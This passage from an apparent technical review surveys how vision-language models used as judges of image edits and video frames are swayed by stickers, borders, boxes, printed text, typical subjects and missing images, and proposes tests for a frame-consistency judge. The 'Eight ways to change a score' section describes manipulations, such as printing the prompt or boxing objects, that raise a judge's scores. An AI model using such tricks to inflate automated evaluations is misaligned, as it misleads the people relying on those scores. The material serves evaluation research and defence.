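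Huang and colleagues checked whether the cues had damaged the edits themselves. VLMs compared the images with and without each cue, and people examined 30 examples of each of the ten visual cues. Only the magnified copy raised serious doubt. People thought it had changed the edit at least slightly in 11 of 30 cases, compared with none of 30 for images that had only been re-saved. The researchers excluded this cue from their totals.

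Five judges scored each edit from 1 to 10 on three criteria. They were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5-Plus and GPT-4o with the VIEScore rubric. The table gives the range of their average shifts for six of the cues:

| Cue in the edited image | Following the instruction | Quality of the edit | Preservation of details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker covering at most 4% of the frame | −1.04 to −0.63 | −1.41 to −0.82 | −1.71 to −0.45 |
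| Word from the instruction across the top | −0.67 to −0.17 | −1.07 to −0.55 | −0.92 to −0.21 |
| Red box around the edited region | −0.39 to +0.03 | −1.17 to −0.25 | −0.86 to −0.11 |
| Black border | −0.26 to +0.05 | −0.45 to +0.02 | −1.06 to −0.40 |
| Brightness raised by 20% | −0.11 to +0.08 | −0.25 to −0.17 | −0.32 to −0.09 |
| Colour saturation raised by 20% | −0.09 to +0.10 | −0.17 to +0.02 | −0.08 to +0.03 |

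A tiny sticker lowered scores more than brightening the whole picture did. Scores from a sixth judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, which was analysed separately, moved in the same direction for the sticker, text, box, border and extra brightness.

Some of these shifts are small compared with a judge's ordinary variation. Simply re-saving the image moved Gemini's instruction-following score by about 1.7 points on average, while adding the sticker moved it by about 1.5. But the sticker consistently lowered Gemini's score, whereas re-saving sometimes raised it and sometimes lowered it.

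The lower scores for preserving details may also be correct, since an edit that leaves an unrequested sticker on the picture has not preserved everything else. The human checks do not settle this, because the annotators had to ignore stickers and overlays and decide only whether the requested edit had survived. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people would need to rate both versions on the same criteria. The lower scores for following the instruction are harder to defend. If the instruction was to remove a car and the car is gone, the edit followed the instruction even if there is a sticker elsewhere. Yet the sticker lowered this score for all five judges, so a fault on one criterion seems to have affected the score on another.

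Such shifts can change a ranking when only one competitor has the cue. On one benchmark with 17 image editors, printing a word across one editor's pictures lowered its rank by an average of 1.5 to 3.6 places, depending on the judge. On another, with eight editors, the drop was less than one place. Taking the median of the five judges did not remove this effect, because all five had shifted in the same direction. The median did remove the effect of naming the model that made the edit, which raised some judges' scores and lowered others'.

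The visual cues also affected choices between two edits. The sticker and the printed word tended to make an image lose, while extra saturation and the watermark had little effect. Swapping the order of the two edits had a much larger effect on some judges. It reversed 60.9% of Qwen3.5-Plus's choices, compared with 10.5% when the same question was repeated.

### Is this salience bias?

The audit by Huang and colleagues shows that a conspicuous but irrelevant object can distort a score. The judges responded even to a small sticker placed away from the edit. This is weaker than evidence of salience bias, in which a judge gives the main subject too much weight. The audit placed some cues in relation to the edited region but did not vary the location or size of the edit, so it cannot show whether a judge gives more weight to a large edit in the centre than to a small one at the side. It also did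 not test whether a judge would overlook a real fault in the background.

A direct test would need comparable faults in prominent and less prominent places, and human ratings of how serious each fault is. Some faults do matter more than others, so a larger deduction for a wrong face is not a bias in itself. One measure is

over-weighting = (judge's deduction for the subject / judge's deduction for the background) / (people's deduction for the subject / people's deduction for the background)

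Suppose people take off 2 points for a dress of the wrong colour and 1 point for a vanished window, while the judge takes off 2 and 0.25. The ratio is 2 for people and 8 for the judge, so the judge over-weights the subject relative to the background by a factor of 4. The researcher would also ask the judge, in a separate call, to list the differences. If the factor is still high for pairs in which the judge lists the window, the problem is weighting, but if the judge rarely lists the window, it is failing to detect the change.

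### Typical images that are wrong

A judge may also favour an image because its subject looks familiar. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) pairs correct images of unusual subjects with incorrect images of typical ones. One prompt describes an animal beside a pond, with a single small branch behind it. The correct image shows a cockroach and one branch, while the incorrect image shows a cat, also an animal, but gets the branch wrong. Other pairs show vehicles, furniture and tableware, or contrast people who fit a social stereotype with people who do not.

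GPT-5 and a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, scored each image separately from 1 to 4, and the researchers counted a success only if the correct image scored higher. People saw both images and chose the one that matched the prompt better:

| Correct image preferred | Animals | People | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 91% | 86% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 51% | 54% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 27% | 38% | 32% |

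The gap between GPT-5 and people is 28 to 35 percentage points, but two features of the test may exaggerate it. People compared the images directly, while the models scored them one at a time. Ties also count as failures, and ties are common on a four-point scale. A judge scoring at random would tie on a quarter of the pairs and succeed on only 37.5%. For animals, GPT-5 scored the wrong image at least as high as the right one in 44% of pairs, but the published results do not separate ties from pairs where the wrong image scored higher.

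It is also unclear how much of the failure comes from typicality, because the error is always in a secondary element, such as the number of branches or the position of a lamp. A judge that failed to count the branches would give both animals full marks, whether or not it preferred cats to cockroaches. The test lacks pairs in which the cat's picture is correct and the cockroach's is wrong. If GPT-5 did much better on those pairs, typicality would be the likely cause. If it did equally badly, the cause would be its failure to count the branches, and the original result would be evidence about background details instead.

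The failures occurred even though the prompt told the judge not to reward images for being more realistic or typical. That instruction may have helped a little, but Roy and colleagues did not run the test without it. Training worked much better. A version of Qwen3-VL-4B trained on similar pairs succeeded on 91% to 98% of pairs. Because the unusual subject is always the correct one in these pairs, the model could have learned to prefer unusual subjects. But it also did well on an independent test of matching images to captions, so it probably learned more than that preference.

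Familiarity can affect what a model reports seeing, not only what it prefers. In *Pattern over Pixels* (2026), models wrote code to reproduce pictures of web pages in which one element broke a repeated pattern. When the repeated elements were cards, the models reproduced the odd one correctly in 21% of cases on average and made it match the others in 70%. When the difference was in the text, and so harder to see, the figures were 8% and 80%. A model judging frames might make the same mistake. If one frame shows a gallery with seven windows, one of them bricked up, and a later frame shows seven ordinary windows, the judge could describe both as a row of windows and report a match.

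### Eight ways to change a score

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, tested whether changes to an image could raise its score for matching a text prompt. Their collection, FRAME, has 500 generated images, many of which deliberately depart from their prompts. Nine VLMs scored them before and after eight manipulations. The indoor scenes, which are closest to the museum story, were among the most affected. The table shows average scores from three of the judges for these 100 images:

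| Indoor scenes | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 1.78 | 1.14 | 1.20 |
| Brighter | 1.83 | 1.29 | 1.27 |
| Altered midtones (gamma) | 1.76 | 1.31 | 1.30 |
| "Reference Image" printed on it | 1.75 | 1.10 | 1.34 |
| One word of the prompt printed on it | 1.78 | 1.25 | 1.29 |
| The whole prompt printed on it | 1.89 | 1.64 | 1.36 |
| Black border | 1.85 | 1.29 | 1.31 |
| Boxes around the main objects | 2.01 | 2.05 | 1.41 |

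The eighth manipulation, a beauty filter, applied only to pictures of people and changed the average score by between −8.3% and +3.8%. Some of the other effects look large as percentages because the original scores were low. The boxes raised the score GPT-4o gave indoor scenes by 80%, or 0.91 points, and the score it gave animals by 78%, or 0.52 points. Printing the whole prompt on the picture raised scores most reliably, and it more than doubled the score that an older model, LLaVA-1.5-13B, gave indoor scenes.

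Hwang and colleagues count any rise in an average score as a successful attack, so their results may not show that every judge is vulnerable to such changes. For GPT-4o mini, the score rose in 22 of 34 combinations of manipulation and subject. If the manipulations had no effect and the scores varied at random, about 17 would rise, with a standard deviation of about 3. The study has no control like the re-saved images in the edit audit, so a small rise, such as GPT-4.1's 0.05 points for brightness, may be noise. Noise is a much less likely explanation for the large effects of the boxes and the printed prompt on GPT-4o.

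How much a warning helped depended on how specific it was. The researchers tried this with GPT-4.1 mini, averaging over four of the five types of picture:

| Rise in the average score | Ordinary prompt | General warning | Manipulation described | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brighter | 5.9% | 6.2% | 0.8% | 5.7% |
| The whole prompt printed on it | 5.8% | 5.3% | 1.4% | 6.0% |
| Black border | 10.4% | 10.1% | 5.6% | 7.4% |
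| Boxes around the main objects | −1.0% | 1.4% | −4.1% | 4.1% |

A general instruction to ignore superficial changes had almost no effect on the judge. Describing the exact manipulation removed most of the effect of brightness and printed text, and about half the effect of the border, but this helps only if the prompt's author knows which manipulation to expect. Having the judge reason before scoring caused the boxes to raise scores, perhaps because they drew its attention to the objects as it worked through the prompt.

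Boxes, borders and printed text mostly raised scores in FRAME but lowered them in the edit audit. Both studies used GPT-4o, so differences between models can't fully explain this. In FRAME, the judge looked for objects named in a prompt, and a box or label could make them seem more clearly present. In the audit, it compared an edit with its source, so any added mark looked like an unrequested change. Frame comparison resembles the audit if the mark appears in only one frame. The effect also varies between models. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which did not involve judging, found that blur, brightness and opacity skewed different models' choices in different ways. Teams therefore need to test the judge they plan to use on their own task.

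### Judges that neglect the image

A more basic failure is to give a score without using the image properly. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, tested 26 VLMs as judges of written answers to questions about images. They removed or replaced part of the input and checked how far the score fell. If the score was y before the change and ŷ after it, on a scale from 1 to 10, the sensitivity for one answer is

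max(y − ŷ, 0) / (y − 1)

A value of 1 means that the score fell all the way to 1, and 0 means that it did not fall. The averages for some of the tests are:

| Change to the input | All models | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 with thinking | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image replaced with a black one | 0.287 | 0.912 | 0.680 | 0.192 |
| Image replaced with an unrelated one | 0.516 | 0.955 | 0.959 | 0.296 |
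| Question replaced with an unrelated one | 0.976 | 0.982 | 0.987 | 1.000 |

At GPT-5.1's average, an answer that scored 9 with its image would still score about 7.5 with a black rectangle in its place. The formula ignores score increases, so random variation alone would produce a positive value, and the true reaction to the missing image may be even weaker. The judges almost always detected a mismatched question but often missed a mismatched image. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* measures the same weakness by comparing a judge's accuracy with and without the image.

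These results concern text answers, which a judge can often assess for plausibility without looking at the image. This isn't possible when a judge compares two frames with no accompanying text, but many frame-comparison prompts include text such as a script or a description of the room. A judge that reads that the woman is "still in the same gallery" may rely on that sentence instead of comparing the walls in the two frames.

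Changing the prompts helped a little. When Lee and colleagues had three judges examine each input in turn before scoring, the average over all nine tests rose from 0.612 to 0.645 for GPT-5 mini, from 0.660 to 0.726 for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 0.647 to 0.653 for LLaVA-Critic-7B. Explaining to the judges what the scores meant made no consistent difference.

### A preserved face in a changed room

Suppose two frames of the museum story show the same woman, but the generator has replaced the gallery's unusual green walls and triangular display case with white walls and an ordinary rectangular case. If a judge gives a single consistency score, several of these weaknesses could inflate it. The face is the most prominent part of both frames and matches perfectly. The second room looks like a typical museum, and the script calls it a museum. The judge may also miss the change in the case's shape.

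No study has tested this combination on frames, so the size of the effect is unknown. The SceneMemBench prompt at least forbids a high score based on a single landmark or a shared style. This rule guides how the judge weighs the evidence, but it cannot help with a change the judge has missed.

Marks meant to help the judge may also make its scores less reliable. A contour like the one in LociArt shows the judge which region to score, but in the edit audit, a red box around the region lowered scores. Of the four cues tested on two benchmarks, only the box clearly reduced agreement with people, lowering rank correlation by an average of 0.086. The audit's prompt did not explain the box, so the judges could have mistaken it for part of the edit. Explaining the box might help, as describing the manipulations did in FRAME. Teams that draw contours should put the same contour in both frames and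 compare the scores with those for unmarked frames.

### Separate questions, crops and lists

A separate background criterion prevents a matching face from raising the score for the room, if the judge answers the question asked. *WorldRoamBench* (2026), a test of long videos from interactive world models, separates memory of the scene from memory of the main character because the scene is mostly a matter of geometry, while the character depends on fine details in a small moving region. It measures scene memory by reconstructing the scene in three dimensions, without relying on a VLM's judgment.

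The levels of a background criterion have to suit both the task and the judge. *GMO-E²DIT* (2026), a paper on editing product images, defines a 10 for background preservation as every pixel preserved and a 7 to 9 as "imperceptible drift". DiffSpot's results make it doubtful that a VLM can tell these levels apart. The levels would also be useless after a camera movement, which changes nearly every pixel.

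Cropping makes a small object fill more of the image. If a window covers 2% of a frame, it covers 32% of a crop that is a quarter as wide and a quarter as high. The crop also removes the face, so the face cannot dominate the score. Giving the judge the crop as a separate image avoids drawing anything on the frame. But cropping loses context, so two crops of a window can match even if the window has moved to another wall. The judge therefore needs the full frames for questions about layout and the crops for questions about details. The strong results for crops in *More Memory, Better Videos?* come from comparing image features, so they do not show that a VLM would do equally well.

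The judge can also list the objects before scoring them. *SIA* (2026), which presents a method for copying selected edits from one image to another, has its judge describe the result first and then check one edit at a time. This keeps the description closer to what is visible than to the listed edits. The judge still sometimes gave a high score to an edit it had marked as undetected, and a program had to correct the contradiction.

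For frames, the judge should list the fixed objects in A and look for each one in B, then do the reverse. Checking in only one direction would miss either removed or added objects. WorldRoamBench handles this by combining two scores with the harmonic mean, one for how much of the old scene survives and one for how much of the new scene was there before. Applied to lists, suppose A has ten objects and nine of them appear in B, which has 15. The two shares are 0.9 and 0.6, and their harmonic mean is

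2 × 0.9 × 0.6 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.72

Objects that the new camera position hides or brings into view should not count as changes. The judge also cannot use a list to detect changes in something it never listed, so the most important objects should come from the script or from a person who has looked at the first frame.

When the camera does not move, a similarity measure can serve as a check on the VLM's judgment. *VLIC* (2025), a paper on image compression, trains on a preference only if a VLM and the similarity measure LPIPS agree, which gave better results than using either one alone.

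### Planting errors in the background

None of these remedies has strong evidence for frame comparison, so a team should run its own perturbation test. It can change the woman's collar in one copy of a frame and remove a window of similar size in another. The two faults should be equally easy for people to see. The test also needs copies in which an image editor has repainted the same areas without changing their content, in case the judge reacts to traces of editing.

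With 100 pairs for each fault, a large gap would be easy to measure. If the judge detects 60% of the collar changes and 35% of the missing windows, the difference is 25 percentage points, with a standard error of about

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 100 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 100) ≈ 0.068

or 7 points. The gap is more than three times its standard error. Running the same pairs with a separate background question, with crops and with an object list would then show which remedy narrows the gap and how many false alarms it adds.

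A simpler check takes only a few calls. The team replaces frame B with a black image and then with a picture of an unrelated room, leaving the script unchanged. The judge should answer that it cannot compare the frames when B is black, and it should give a very low score for the room when B shows the unrelated one. A judge that gives either pair a high score is relying on the script.
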